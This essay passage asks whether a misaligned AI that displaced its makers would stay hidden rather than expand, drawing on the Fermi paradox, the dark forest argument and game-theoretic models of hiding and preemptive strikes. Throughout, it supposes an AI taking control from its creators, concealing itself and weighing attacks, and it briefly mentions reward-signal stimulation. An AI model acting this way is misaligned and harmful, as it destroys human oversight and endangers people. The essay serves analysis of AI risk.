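# Would fear of hidden rivals keep an AI from expanding visibly into space?

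## The silent sky, misaligned AI and the dark forest argument

The dark forest argument is the claim that detectable activity in space invites destruction by hidden rivals, so the civilizations that survive are those that stay silent. The name comes from a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. People mostly discuss the argument as a possible reason why astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrial intelligence, but it also bears on what an AI might do after displacing the civilization that built it and taking control of its home star system. People usually expect such an AI to spread outward for matter and energy, on a scale that distant astronomers could see. If the dark forest argument is sound, the AI might have reason to stay home or to spread quietly.

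The Fermi paradox goes back to a lunch in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) sets out the puzzle in *Where Are They?*. Our galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars, the observable universe has on the order of 100 billion galaxies, and many planetary systems are much older than ours, yet nobody has seen an alien visitor or picked up an alien signal. Distance does little to explain this. Bostrom imagines self-replicating probes that land on a moon or asteroid, mine it and build copies of themselves. They could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in perhaps twenty million at a hundredth. Both are short compared with the billions of years intelligent life took to evolve.

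Something must therefore make it rare for dead matter to become a civilization that spreads visibly through space. *The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), gave this obstacle its name. Hanson lists nine steps, from the right kind of star system through self-copying molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals to a "colonization explosion". Of the billion trillion stars (10^21) in our past universe, none seems to have led to such an explosion, so the filter must be enormous. Hanson counts roughly eleven hard steps, which would be enough if each let through about one case in a hundred, since 100^11 is 10^22. He suspects that most of the difficulty lies in biological steps already behind us. If it lies ahead, something stops almost every civilization at about our stage.

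### Why misaligned AI looks like a filter, and why it may not be one

Bostrom argues that a filter in our future would have to stop virtually every civilization. Asteroid impacts don't qualify, because some civilizations would get lucky and go on to colonize space. A better candidate would be a technology that nearly all advanced civilizations discover and that nearly always ruins them.

Misaligned AI seems to fit the description of a Great Filter. Here the term means an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and can act without them. Bostrom includes superintelligent AI "with destructive goals" in his list of catastrophes, and others have since made the case at length. Mark Bailey (2023) presented it to the intelligence community as a lesson from astrobiology in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* Michael Garrett of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics proposed artificial superintelligence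 as the filter in a paper that Centauri Dreams discusses in *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). Garrett's own summary in The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, describes it as a bottleneck that could keep most life from ever becoming a space-faring civilization.

One objection, referred to here as the visibility objection, is that misaligned AI cannot explain a silent sky, because an AI which destroyed its makers should itself expand and be seen. A nuclear war can leave a dead planet, but a misaligned AI would outlast the makers it killed and have the same reasons as anyone else to want stars and asteroids. Hanson made the point in brackets in a blog post: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." Gregory Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, quotes the remark and develops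 it into a full argument ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI). The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Great filter* credits Katja Grace with noticing the point first, in 2010, and says that people often overlook it, including Bostrom.

A little algebra shows how much turns on one number. Take a civilization at our stage, and let *a* be the chance that a misaligned AI displaces it. Let *v* be the chance that such an AI then expands visibly, and *w* the chance that the makers do so if they stay in charge. The chance that this planet ends up as a visible source of expansion is

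*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

If *v* and *w* are equal, *a* drops out, and how many civilizations lose control of their machines doesn't affect how the sky looks. If *v* is close to one and *a* is 0.9, at least nine in ten such civilizations end in visible expansion, which makes the silence harder to explain. Misaligned AI works as a filter only if *v* is very small.

Lewis also argues that anyone who thinks the filter lies ahead should put less weight on expansionist AI as the main danger, while anyone sure that such AI is the main danger should think the filter lies mostly behind us. The objection gives little reason to think AI is safe, though. Lewis allows that the sky could be empty and AI still very dangerous if a planet had one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and that life had one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

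So defenders of AI as a filter need a reason for *v* to be small, and commenters under Lewis's post suggested several. One was that an AI might have goals that need few resources, such as stimulating its own reward signal. That could be true of some AIs, but Bostrom's remark about expansion in general, that it takes only one match to start a fire, applies here too. Another was that expansion could be too fast for almost anyone to see it coming. A front that crosses the galaxy's 100,000 light-years at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives only about a century behind its own light. A second commenter replied that if civilizations were common and spread that fast, they would have taken most of the available worlds long ago, and a young civilization looking up at an empty sky this late in the universe's history would be very rare. That seems right, since very fast expansion shortens the warning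 but doesn't explain why we are here at all.

A more recent post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, recasts the filter as a cap on a civilization's visible footprint, whether or not anyone goes extinct. It argues that any industry large enough to be visible between the stars needs heavy computation first, and that heavy computation leads to general AI well before it leads to large-scale space industry, so AI arrives in time to impose the cap. It is unclear why every AI would keep the footprint small. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* wrote that we would see the artifacts of such AIs unless they "magically" stopped growing before they became observable.

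Fear would be a non-magical reason for an AI not to expand visibly. Someone who believes that misaligned AIs generally try to consume everything in reach, but who sees no trace of one, can conclude that civilizations are rare or that AIs of this kind are rare. They could also conclude that such AIs are common but hiding, because each has worked out that something worse could be listening. Bailey comes close to this last position. Al-Sibai, in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”*, quotes his warning that it may be unwise to signal our existence to an extraterrestrial AI. The warning only makes sense if that AI has outlived its makers and astronomers have not yet noticed it.

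The reply may suit an AI even better than a biological species. Hanson expects expansion because, in any population with internal competition, somebody will try it even if most would rather not, and the descendants of those who try will come to dominate. He concedes that this reasoning fails without internal competition, and says that suppressing competition would take something like a strong world government with control over reproduction, local growth and the spread of ideas. A single AI that has displaced its makers could have that control. It would still have a reason to expand, because more matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Hanson points out that even a civilization of virtual-reality addicts would want bigger computers, so the danger from hidden rivals would have to outweigh the benefit of more resources to keep an AI home.

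### Liu Cixin's version

In *The Dark Forest*, an invasion fleet from the planet Trisolaris is about four hundred years away from Earth. Ye Wenjie, the astrophysicist who first brought the two worlds into contact, had earlier suggested that Luo Ji, a former astronomer, take up a new subject called "cosmic sociology", and had given him two axioms for it. The first is that survival is the primary need of civilization. The second is that civilizations keep growing and expanding, while the total matter in the universe stays constant.

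She adds two further ideas and leaves him to work out what they imply. The first is the chain of suspicion. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benign. Even if both are benign, A cannot know whether B believes this of A, or whether B thinks that A believes it of B, and so on. People on Earth can often end such a chain by talking, but minds that have nothing in common and are light-years apart mostly cannot. The second is the technological explosion, in which a civilization's technology leaps ahead within a few centuries. A message or a fleet might take at least that long to cross the distance between two civilizations. A neighbour that looks primitive through a telescope may therefore be the stronger of the two by the time anything reaches it, so its weakness is no reason to leave it alone.

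Luo concludes that a civilization cannot safely ignore a neighbour or greet it, since a greeting gives away its own position. He pictures the universe as a dark forest full of armed hunters. When one of them finds any other life, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them", in a passage Andrews quotes in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*. Luo tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a star 50 light-years away, goes into hibernation, and wakes to learn that somebody has destroyed the star. He then forces a truce on Trisolaris by threatening to broadcast its position, although this would also give away Earth's.

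The dark forest argument is a fictional plot, not evidence, but its premises are definite enough that later writers have turned them into formal games. Some of them also apply fairly easily to AI. An AI that had been through an intelligence explosion, in which a system rapidly improves far beyond its makers, would readily accept that a weak neighbour can become a strong one. The growth axiom is more of a problem. Growth makes neighbours dangerous to one another because they will eventually want the same matter, but a civilization that must keep growing will find it hard to stay hidden.

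### Berserkers and hunters

Liu named the idea, but most of its parts are older. From 1963 Fred Saberhagen published stories about Berserkers, self-reproducing machines that roam the galaxy and destroy life. The astronomer David Brin took the possibility seriously in "The Great Silence", his 1983 review of explanations for the Fermi paradox, and called such machines "deadly probes". He noted that even if life is common and interstellar travel is easy, a single civilization that once released them could explain the silence, because they would destroy every later civilization soon after it discovered radio. In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), a character compares humanity to a baby lost in the woods, whose crying draws the wolves.

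The Berserker hypothesis and the dark forest argument make different predictions about how many others are still out there. Berserkers hunt all life, so the sky is quiet because almost nobody is left. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford describes this to Andrews as "the nightmare scenario", in which somebody long ago decided to destroy every planet found to have life or technology. In a dark forest there may be a great many survivors, all of them quiet. The attacker there is a hunter, meaning a hidden civilization or AI that attacks others once they give themselves away.

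This difference matters a great deal to an AI deciding how to behave. If machines are searching every star system, silence only delays discovery at best, and the AI might do better to arm itself or scatter copies widely. If hunters wait for a signal, silence could protect it completely. The two cases can overlap, since Brin's probes could be reacting to radio. One commenter on Lewis's post imagined an old civilization with outposts buried in the crust of every planet, which eliminates anyone who sets out to take over the galaxy. An AI could not hide from that civilization, so only restraint would help.

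Hanson asked why predatory probes would not also colonize the systems they visit, and the same objection applies to hunters. Colonies would supply more probes and deny resources to competitors, and if the colonists could hide where they came from, the hunters would have nothing to lose. On that reasoning, hunters should be as visible as anyone else. But if a colony can be traced back to its founder, or if the hunter values the colony itself and would hate to see it destroyed, the hunter has the same reason to stay small as its prey. The dark forest argument requires hunters to have that reason too.

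### Three claims that need separate arguments

Discussions of the dark forest often combine three claims: that a civilization should hide, that it should attack any others it finds, and that all civilizations do both. The novel presents them together, but each can be true without the others.

The case for hiding requires only that hunters might exist and that the losses from hiding are smaller than the risk it removes. An AI could accept this and never attack anybody. A preemptive strike, made because the other side might attack first, now or later, is much harder to justify. It makes sense only if the attacker can expect to destroy the target without being destroyed in return. A strike may also reveal the attacker, so a civilization that is serious about hiding has a reason not to strike.

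The idea that everyone both hides and hunts is a claim about how the galaxy actually is. It can explain the silent sky only if everyone, or nearly everyone, hides, though a few hunters might be enough to keep all the others quiet.

The objections that scientists put to Andrews apply to different parts of the argument. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier doubts that all alien societies would reach the same fearful conclusion, given that cultures on Earth do not. This is a strong objection to the claim that every society hides, but it hardly weakens the case that hiding is prudent for any one of them. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, finds preemptive attack odd between societies so far apart, each with nearly limitless worlds of its own to exploit. If he is right, there is much less reason to strike, and hiding is less urgent because there are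 fewer attackers to fear. He also doubts that a technological society can reliably conceal itself, which would undermine hiding however strong the motive.

To decide whether to build something visible around its star, an AI has to estimate the chance that at least one hunter is in range and what it would give up by staying hidden. It does not have to assume that the universal claim is true.

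## When hiding is better than being seen

In the blog post *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun Ou (2026) rebuilds Liu's argument as a formal game and expresses the choice between hiding and being seen as a single inequality. Ou checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

Although Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, Ou warns that it can't confirm that those assumptions hold in the real universe or that the English sentence beside a theorem matches the formula. The warning is fair, since Ou had to revise the post in September 2026 to withdraw a claim about the chain of suspicion. The algebra was correct, but one of the assumptions had no basis in the novel.

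### Why the two axioms are not enough

In Ou's strict version of the survival axiom, a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it doesn't. Together with the growth axiom, this creates pressure toward conflict, but the two axioms alone don't produce a dark forest. Ou describes four situations in which both hold and peace is still possible.

Suppose civilizations could reliably check each other's intentions. A civilization would then do better to wait than to attack if it knew its neighbour would never strike. If no hostile civilizations were left, being discovered would do it no harm, and it would do better to reveal itself and enjoy the benefits of contact.

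Enforceable agreements could also keep the peace if an enforcer punished attackers often enough. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target. A civilization that waits dies with probability at most *q*, even if the other side strikes. In Ou's game, a civilization that strikes first dies only if its strike fails and the target's reply succeeds, with probability (1 − *q*) × *q*. Striking first therefore lowers the risk of destruction by at most *q*². If an enforcer adds at least that much to the attacker's risk, striking is never the safer choice. For strikes that succeed seven times in ten, the enforcer would have to destroy about half of all attackers.

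Strong defence gives the same result more simply, because a strike that cannot succeed wastes whatever it costs.

Finally, frequent contact can keep the peace between two civilizations if both care enough about the future, because each can threaten to answer any strike with strikes in every later round. If mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side per round, striking a restrained neighbour is worth 5, and mutual striking is worth 1, then Ou's condition is that the next round must count for at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or half, as much as the present one. Distance makes this condition hard to meet, because a round cannot be shorter than the time light takes to go there and back. If the neighbour is 50 light-years away, a round lasts at least a century, and each side must discount the future by less than about 0.7 per cent a year. Ou concedes that a patient enough civilization partly escapes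 the problem.

Agreements and threats restrain civilizations that respond to incentives, but not those that attack whatever the consequences, and even a few of those are a reason to stay hidden. Only strong defence, or proof that nobody hostile is out there, would remove that reason altogether.

### The five added conditions

To get from the axioms to a dark forest, Ou adds five conditions:

- No authority anywhere can enforce agreements or punish those who break them.
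- Nobody can verify anybody else's intentions. Friendly and hostile civilizations can send identical messages, so a message leaves the listener's estimate of the danger where it was.
- Nothing travels faster than light, so news of a neighbour is always out of date and contact is too rare for threats and reputations to work well.
- A civilization's technology can leap ahead in less time than it takes to exchange messages.
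- Striking first can improve the attacker's own chance of survival, at least for some combinations of cost and success rate.

The conditions on intentions and technology are formal versions of Liu's chain of suspicion and technological explosion. Ou shows that if any one condition is removed, there is a case in which part of the dark forest argument fails.

Some of these conditions are open to doubt, including the one on technology. Ou originally took any randomness in growth to be enough for a weak civilization to overtake a strong one, but the corrected version requires leaps of unlimited size. Physics may not allow them, since thermodynamics, the speed of light and the difficulty of computation could all set limits. Human technology has accelerated at times but has never jumped several orders of magnitude in an instant, though this is evidence from only one civilization.

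The condition on intentions leaves out signals that are hard to fake, such as irreversibly disarming, giving away resources or publishing technology. In Ou's simplest model, such a signal separates friend from enemy when a benign sender loses no more by sending it than it gains from being trusted, and a hostile sender loses at least that much. It is an open question whether any signal would work this way between stars. Even if one did, it would help a hidden civilization less than one that others have already found, because sending it would normally reveal the sender's position.

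The case for hiding can hold despite most of these doubts. It requires only that some civilizations are hostile, that some way of hiding makes detection less likely, and that the loss from extinction outweighs the benefits of being seen.

### The rule for hiding

Ou compares two choices, revealing and hiding, using these quantities:

- λR is the chance that others detect the civilization if it reveals itself, and λH is the chance that they detect it if it hides.
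- ρD is its risk of extinction once somebody has detected it, and ρ0 is its risk of extinction while nobody has.
- *M* is the loss from extinction, in the same units as the other gains and costs.
- *B* is the benefit of being open, and *C* is the cost of hiding.

A civilization that reveals itself can end up either detected or undetected, and each case carries its own risk of death. Adding the two and multiplying by *M* gives its expected loss, so that

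value of revealing = −[λR × ρD + (1 − λR) × ρ0] × *M* + *B*

value of hiding = −[λH × ρD + (1 − λH) × ρ0] × *M* − *C*.

Most of the terms cancel when the second line is subtracted from the first. Hiding is better exactly when

(λR − λH) × (ρD − ρ0) × *M* > *B* + *C*.

The left side is the expected loss that hiding avoids, which is the product of how much hiding lowers the chance of detection, how much more dangerous life is after detection, and how bad extinction would be. The right side is what the hider gives up, which includes the resources it continually spends on concealment and the benefits of openness it forgoes.

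Suppose a civilization has a 0.5 chance of being detected if it is open and a 0.1 chance if it hides. If detected, it has a 0.07 chance of extinction (a 0.1 chance that the finder is hostile, times a 0.7 chance that the strike succeeds). Otherwise, it has no risk of extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, openness has a 3.5 per cent chance of extinction and an expected loss of 3.5, while hiding has a 0.7 per cent chance and an expected loss of 0.7. Hiding is better if the benefits of openness plus any other losses from hiding total less than 2.8.

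Changing one number at a time shows how much that limit can move:

| Case | λR − λH | ρD − ρ0 | *M* | Hiding wins if *B* + *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 0.07 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Poor concealment (λH = 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Ten possible attackers, each with a 0.07 chance of killing | 0.4 | 0.52 | 100 | about 21 |
| Extinction ten times as bad | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1,000 | 28 |

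Hiding is worthwhile only if it works. If Berserkers are already searching every star system, λH is close to λR, so the left side is close to zero no matter how deadly they are.

The case with ten attackers illustrates a general result in Ou's post. If every other civilization is a possible attacker, the risk after detection rises with their number, and the reason to hide gets stronger. So if hiding is right among a few civilizations, it is also right among many.

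Ou treats the requirement that ρD exceed ρ0 as a weak one, since any hostile civilizations would make detection dangerous. This is mostly right, but the requirement is that a civilization be in more danger after detection than before. That follows if whatever threatens a hidden civilization also threatens a visible one, so that detection only adds threats. It could fail if being seen also brought protection from a friendly civilization.

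The inequality also accounts only for whether detection happens, not when. Suppose the chance of detection per century is 0.5 for the open civilization and 0.1 for the hidden one. After twenty centuries, others will almost certainly have found the open civilization, and there is about an 88 per cent chance that they will have found the hidden one too. The gap between the two probabilities will have shrunk from 0.4 to 0.12. Hiding still delays detection, which a civilization would presumably value, but the inequality does not count a later death as better than an earlier one.

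### How bad extinction has to be

For any fixed *B* and *C*, a large enough *M* makes hiding better, provided that hiding lowers the chance of detection and detection is dangerous. The result is persuasive mainly for this reason. In the original example, if openness and the savings from not hiding were together worth 5, *M* would have to exceed about 179 for hiding to be better. Someone who thinks extinction is bad enough can always conclude that a civilization should hide, even if broadcasting adds only slightly to the danger.

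A finite *M*, however large, can satisfy the survival axiom only if a civilization's other gains are bounded. Suppose that everything else it could gain or lose is worth between −10 and +10. The worst outcome in which it survives is then worth −10, and the best outcome in which it dies is worth 10 − *M*, so survival always comes first if *M* is more than 20, twice the bound. If the other gains had no upper limit, some gain would always be large enough to make up for extinction, whatever the value of *M*. Ou proves both results and then assumes that the gains are bounded.

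Even with bounded gains, an *M* that satisfies the survival axiom may be far too small to make hiding worthwhile. The axiom ranks outcomes, but a civilization deciding whether to hide must compare risks. With *M* at 25 and the other numbers as before, hiding avoids an expected loss of only 0.7, so a civilization that would not accept certain extinction for any reward would still broadcast if *B* + *C* came to 1. Similarly, many people accept a small risk of a fatal crash to drive to a restaurant, though hardly any would accept certain death for the meal.

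The less risk hiding removes, the larger *M* must be for hiding to be better. In the example, hiding lowers the chance of extinction by 0.028, so *M* must be about 36 times *B* + *C*. If hiding lowered it by one in a million, *M* would have to be a million times *B* + *C*.

If survival also came first when comparing risks, no benefit would justify even the slightest increase in the chance of extinction. A civilization would then hide whenever hiding made extinction any less likely, even if that meant giving up everything else it valued. Ou doesn't claim that real civilizations must be like this. They might accept some danger for the sake of knowledge, beauty or moral principle, and Ou says that this would considerably soften the model's extreme conclusions.

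### Broadcasting is not expansion

In Ou's model, revealing means broadcasting, and *B* is the benefit of cooperating with whoever hears. That benefit is probably small, because any reply would take years or centuries to arrive and the broadcaster could not be sure it was honest. Staying off the radio also has few drawbacks. With the right side of the inequality this small, even a modest risk makes silence sensible, and this part of Ou's argument seems sound. In Ou's simulations, most civilizations stop broadcasting when some of the others are hostile.

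A civilization that gives up open expansion loses much more than conversation. It also loses the matter and energy of every other star system it might have settled, which belong on the right side of the inequality. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount, counts its home system as 1, and could settle one per cent of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. *B* is then about a billion. With the same detection and death risks as before, the civilization should hide only if its own extinction would be at least as bad as losing about 36 billion home systems.

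The formula needs a small change before it can handle expansion, because Ou adds *B* whether or not the civilization survives. This hardly matters for the small benefits of a broadcast, but a civilization that dies loses its stars. Counting *B* only if the civilization survives lowers the value of expanding by 3.5 per cent in this example, which is nowhere near enough to change the answer. A much higher risk of death would matter more, and a civilization that fills one per cent of the galaxy may be easier to detect than one that sends a radio message. But even if detection and death were both certain for the expander and impossible for the hider, hiding could be worth more than a gain this large only if the civilization had to survive to enjoy it, or if *M* were above a billion.

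The assumption that gains are bounded therefore matters much more here than it did for broadcasting. Liu's growth axiom does imply a limit, since nobody can own more than all the matter there is, but a limit that high does little to keep *B* small. Ou's formal model never uses the growth axiom, so it leaves out the attraction of all that matter. For an AI, much would depend on whether its goals make the billionth star system worth about as much as the second, or almost nothing.

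The model also has no option for expanding quietly. A civilization that could settle other systems while only slightly raising its chance of detection might get much of the benefit of expanding without most of the risk.

### A game in which hiding always wins

Navarro and Pereau (2026) report a stronger-sounding result in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, published in the journal *Games*. They model several episodes of Liu's trilogy as separate games, including one they call the survival game. Dam (2026) describes this game in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a paper about when one civilization should attack another. Earth and Trisolaris know of each other and know that other civilizations may exist. Navarro and Pereau conclude that "remaining hidden is a strictly dominant strategy", meaning that hiding is better for each side whatever the other does.

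Hiding dominates because, in the game, a civilization that reveals its position is destroyed at once, either by the other player or by somebody unknown. The game leaves no chance that nobody hears, that the listeners are friendly, or that the strike misses. In Ou's terms, this is close to setting λR and ρD to 1 and both λH and ρ0 to 0. The rule then reduces to *M* > *B* + *C*, so the civilization should hide unless openness is worth more to it than survival. With *M* at 100, the limit on *B* + *C* rises from 2.8 to 100.

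Two of their other games build similar assumptions into the payoffs. In the first-contact game, when there are more than two civilizations, revealing Earth's position risks an attack by a third, and Navarro and Pereau assign this a payoff of zero. In the deterrence game, revealing both positions leads to the destruction of both planets.

These games are reasonable models of the novel, but they add little to the case for hiding in the real universe because they assume that being seen is dangerous. Under Ou's rule, when the risk of death after detection is only 7 per cent, fairly modest benefits make openness worthwhile. The case for hiding therefore depends heavily on how often those who find a civilization would attack it.

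## Whether a rival that finds you would attack

In the example used for the hiding rule, a detected civilization had a 7 per cent chance of extinction, because one finder in ten was hostile and seven strikes in ten succeeded. The other nine finders left it alone. Liu argues, however, that even a civilization with no wish to harm anyone would attack, out of fear of what its neighbour might do. If all ten finders attacked, the risk after detection would be 70 per cent.

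### How fear could make peaceful neighbours attack

Suppose two armed strangers meet on a narrow path. Both want to walk on unharmed, but each might shoot for fear that the other will, and knowing that the other has the same fear gives each another reason to shoot. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. It is also known as a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a government. Liu's chain of suspicion is the same mechanism between parties light-years apart.

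Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact would be a trap of this kind because the two sides could not escape it by communicating. They adopt a view from the philosophy of language on which words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting, so a stranger can learn a language only by interacting with its speakers. Two civilizations that exchange radio signals across many light-years share no setting and can hardly interact. They could trade messages for centuries without understanding any of them. *A Game of Stars* concludes that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival, and that spreading knowledge of another civilization's location would be dangerous.

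They adapt their informal game from the Cold War. According to Dam, they find that attacking first is the "risk dominant" strategy for humanity, though they add that the advice to do so "might be premature". That caution seems right, because failing to communicate leaves each side with whatever fear it began with, and whether that fear justifies an attack depends on what the attack would achieve. Translation may also matter less than they suggest, since either side could lie even if both understood each other perfectly.

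### The threshold for striking

*Dark Forest Theory* puts numbers on the choice. Two civilizations have located each other, and each must decide whether to strike or wait. Let *r* be the chance that the other side strikes and *K* the cost of making a strike, with *q* (the chance that a strike succeeds) and *M* (the loss from extinction) as before. Then

value of waiting = −*r* × *q* × *M*

value of striking = −(1 − *q*) × *q* × *M* − *K*.

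The danger in striking is still that the strike fails and the target's reply succeeds. Striking is better exactly when

*r* > *r*\* = 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

If *q* is 0.7 and the cost is negligible, striking carries a 21 per cent chance of death however aggressive the neighbour is, while waiting carries a chance of 0.7 × *r*. The two are equal when *r* is 0.3, so a civilization should strike only if it thinks its neighbour is more than 30 per cent likely to attack.

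Caring more about avoiding extinction changes this very little. In the hiding rule, a large enough *M* always made hiding better. Here, striking and not striking both risk extinction, so *M* multiplies both risks and mostly cancels out. A larger *M* lowers the threshold only by making what the attacker gives up to strike matter less in comparison, and never below 1 − *q*.

A rule in a 2026 preprint by Kwan Hong Tan, *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian game*, may lead to attack more readily. As Dam reports it, the civilization that receives a signal strikes if and only if μ is at least *C*/*D*. Presumably μ is the chance that the sender is dangerous, *C* is the cost of striking and *D* is the harm that a strike prevents. If so, the threshold falls towards zero as the harm grows, and a civilization that feared enough harm would strike on almost any suspicion. That could be reasonable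 if a strike only used up resources, but not if a failed strike could get the attacker killed, as in Ou's game.

### Why the chain of suspicion can stop

Ou starts from a base threat, π, which is the chance that a neighbour will attack no matter what anyone else does. It combines the chance that the neighbour is already hostile with the chance that it becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. If each is 5 per cent, π is just under 10 per cent. Ou concedes that this assumes that a civilization that becomes able to destroy others is also willing to, which probably makes π too high.

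The chain then adds fear to fear. Suppose that a peaceful neighbour strikes with a probability equal to its own estimate of the danger. Then each further round of "it may fear that I fear it" turns an estimate of *r* into

π + (1 − π) × *r*.

With π at 0.1, the estimate rises from 10 per cent to 19, then to 27, and reaches 89 after twenty rounds. It approaches certainty for any base threat above zero. Ou later withdrew this claim.

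A peaceful civilization attacks only if the danger it sees exceeds its threshold, so it is a mistake to treat its degree of fear as its chance of attacking. With a threshold of 30 per cent and a base threat of 10 per cent, before counting attacks made out of fear, no peaceful civilization attacks. The estimated danger then stays at 10 per cent, however many further rounds of reasoning follow. If the base threat is 35 per cent, every peaceful civilization is over its threshold at once, and the estimate jumps to certainty.

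When thresholds differ, the chain can stop partway. Suppose a quarter of peaceful civilizations have excellent weapons and strike when the estimated danger is above 0.05, while the rest strike only above 0.5. The quarter strikes, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.325, and nobody else joins in. If the rest had a threshold of 0.3, they would strike too. The original calculation is equivalent to assuming that thresholds are spread evenly from zero to one, which Liu's axioms don't imply. Under that assumption, each rise in the estimate leads more civilizations to strike.

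### Two stable outcomes

Both peace and war are therefore possible in Ou's game. With *q* at 0.7 and a base threat of 0.1, a civilization that expects peaceful neighbours to wait faces a danger of only 0.1, below the threshold, so it waits too. If it expects them all to strike, the danger is 1 and it strikes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, in which everyone prefers to cooperate, but only if the others do. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* applies the same model to Hobbes and points out that always attacking first need not be rational there, partly because others will see an aggressor as someone to eliminate.

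One way to choose between the two outcomes is to find the risk-dominant move, which is the better one against an even chance that a peaceful neighbour strikes. In the example, an even chance gives a total danger of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. This is above 0.3, so striking is risk-dominant even though mutual restraint is stable and better for both. Ou shows that, when the strike's cost is negligible, striking is risk-dominant whenever *q* exceeds (1 − π)/2, which is 0.45 here.

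The table uses a base threat of 0.1 throughout and leaves out what an attacker would lose by striking. The third column gives the share of peaceful neighbours that would have to strike before the rest would be better off striking too.

| Strike success *q* | Threshold *r*\* | Share that tips the rest | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 67% | Restraint |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | Striking |
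| 0.7 | 0.3 | 22% | Striking |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | None needed | Striking, the only stable outcome |

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a basis for the even chance in 1993. Suppose each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *q*. A civilization whose estimate is above 0.9 strikes whatever it expects peaceful neighbours to do, because the base threat alone is over its threshold. If its estimate is just under 0.9, its neighbour's is about as likely to be higher as lower, so it faces roughly an even chance of attack and strikes as well. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 0.45, where an even chance no longer justifies a strike. Ou verified this in Lean for the dark forest game.

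The result requires each side to know much about how the other estimates and reasons. Civilizations that cannot translate each other's messages may not know that. If they did, they might also be able to coordinate on restraint. Gestures of reassurance that require a sacrifice might help, although *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) finds that they can prevent needless wars but can also entrench a stalemate once violence has begun.

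A more basic problem is that the value of striking in Ou's formula doesn't depend on *r*, so a civilization that strikes is safe even from an attack the other side has already launched. Between stars, a strike can't stop one that is already on its way. If both sides strike and *q* is 1, both survive in the formula, which makes sense only if each hits the other first.

The formula can allow for this. Let *s* be the share of the attacks a civilization fears that would be in flight before its own strike landed, and suppose the target sends only one. Without costs, the threshold becomes (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s* × *q*). With *q* at 0.7, it rises from 0.3 to 0.46 if *s* is 0.5, and to 0.81 if *s* is 0.9, at which point restraint is risk-dominant. If *s* is 1, striking never helps. Two frightened neighbours that find each other at about the same time are close to that last case, because each would launch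 any panicked attack years before the other's strike arrived. Striking protects much better against a neighbour that is harmless now but may become dangerous later.

### A neighbour that is catching up

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated a strong civilization watching a weaker one that may overtake it. The stronger side always destroys the weaker if it attacks within range, and attacks and observations are instantaneous. A "selfish" civilization incurs no penalty for attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which has some moral objection to killing, incurs a tenth of the penalty for being destroyed.

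Selfish civilizations always attacked a neighbour that might overtake them. Ou's threshold implies this, because when an attack is certain to succeed and has no downside for the attacker, *r*\* is zero and any fear is enough to prompt one.

When the stronger of two weakly universalist civilizations treated its neighbour as acting at random, it attacked more often the surer it was of falling behind. When it treated the neighbour as a reasoning agent with the same moral objection, it never attacked. It could work out that the neighbour, once ahead, would have nothing to fear from it and so no reason to spend resources on an attack. Reasoning one step further about the neighbour made peace more likely, which is the opposite of what the chain of suspicion would suggest.

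Attacks returned when Kuusela and Roy gave each civilization a 50 per cent belief that the other was selfish. When the stronger civilization was fairly sure of being overtaken, it attacked in up to about 23 per cent of runs. The weaker one, which had almost never hidden before, hid between 30 and 50 per cent of the time. The margin of error on the 23 per cent is nearly 25 percentage points either way, so the result is better evidence that such attacks can happen than of how often they would. The assumption that the stronger side never fails also removes the main reason to hold back in Ou's game.

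### Ou's two simulations

Ou also tested the argument in two simulated universes, running each setting twelve times for 3,000 steps. In both universes, unlike in the two-player game, light takes time to arrive, strikes travel at the speed of light, and one civilization can find another without being found.

In the selection model, a hundred civilizations each inherit whether to broadcast and whether to strike others they find. A tenth are hostile and always strike. A failed strike brings retaliation, and any strike may reveal the attacker to others. When a civilization dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, sometimes with a mutation, and civilizations with more peaceful contacts are copied more often.

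Broadcasting fell from 70 per cent of civilizations to at most 5 per cent in every run. The habit of striking fell to at most 2 per cent, even though strikes succeeded seven times in ten and the two-player game makes striking risk-dominant at that rate. Striking declined because detection was rarely mutual. Most of the civilizations that a striker killed had never found it, so killing them removed no immediate threat, while failed strikes and exposure put the striker in real danger. Striking survived among peaceful civilizations only when Ou made 30 per cent of civilizations hostile, raised the success rate to 95 per cent and made strikes invisible to third parties. Even then, a majority had the habit in only four of the twelve runs.

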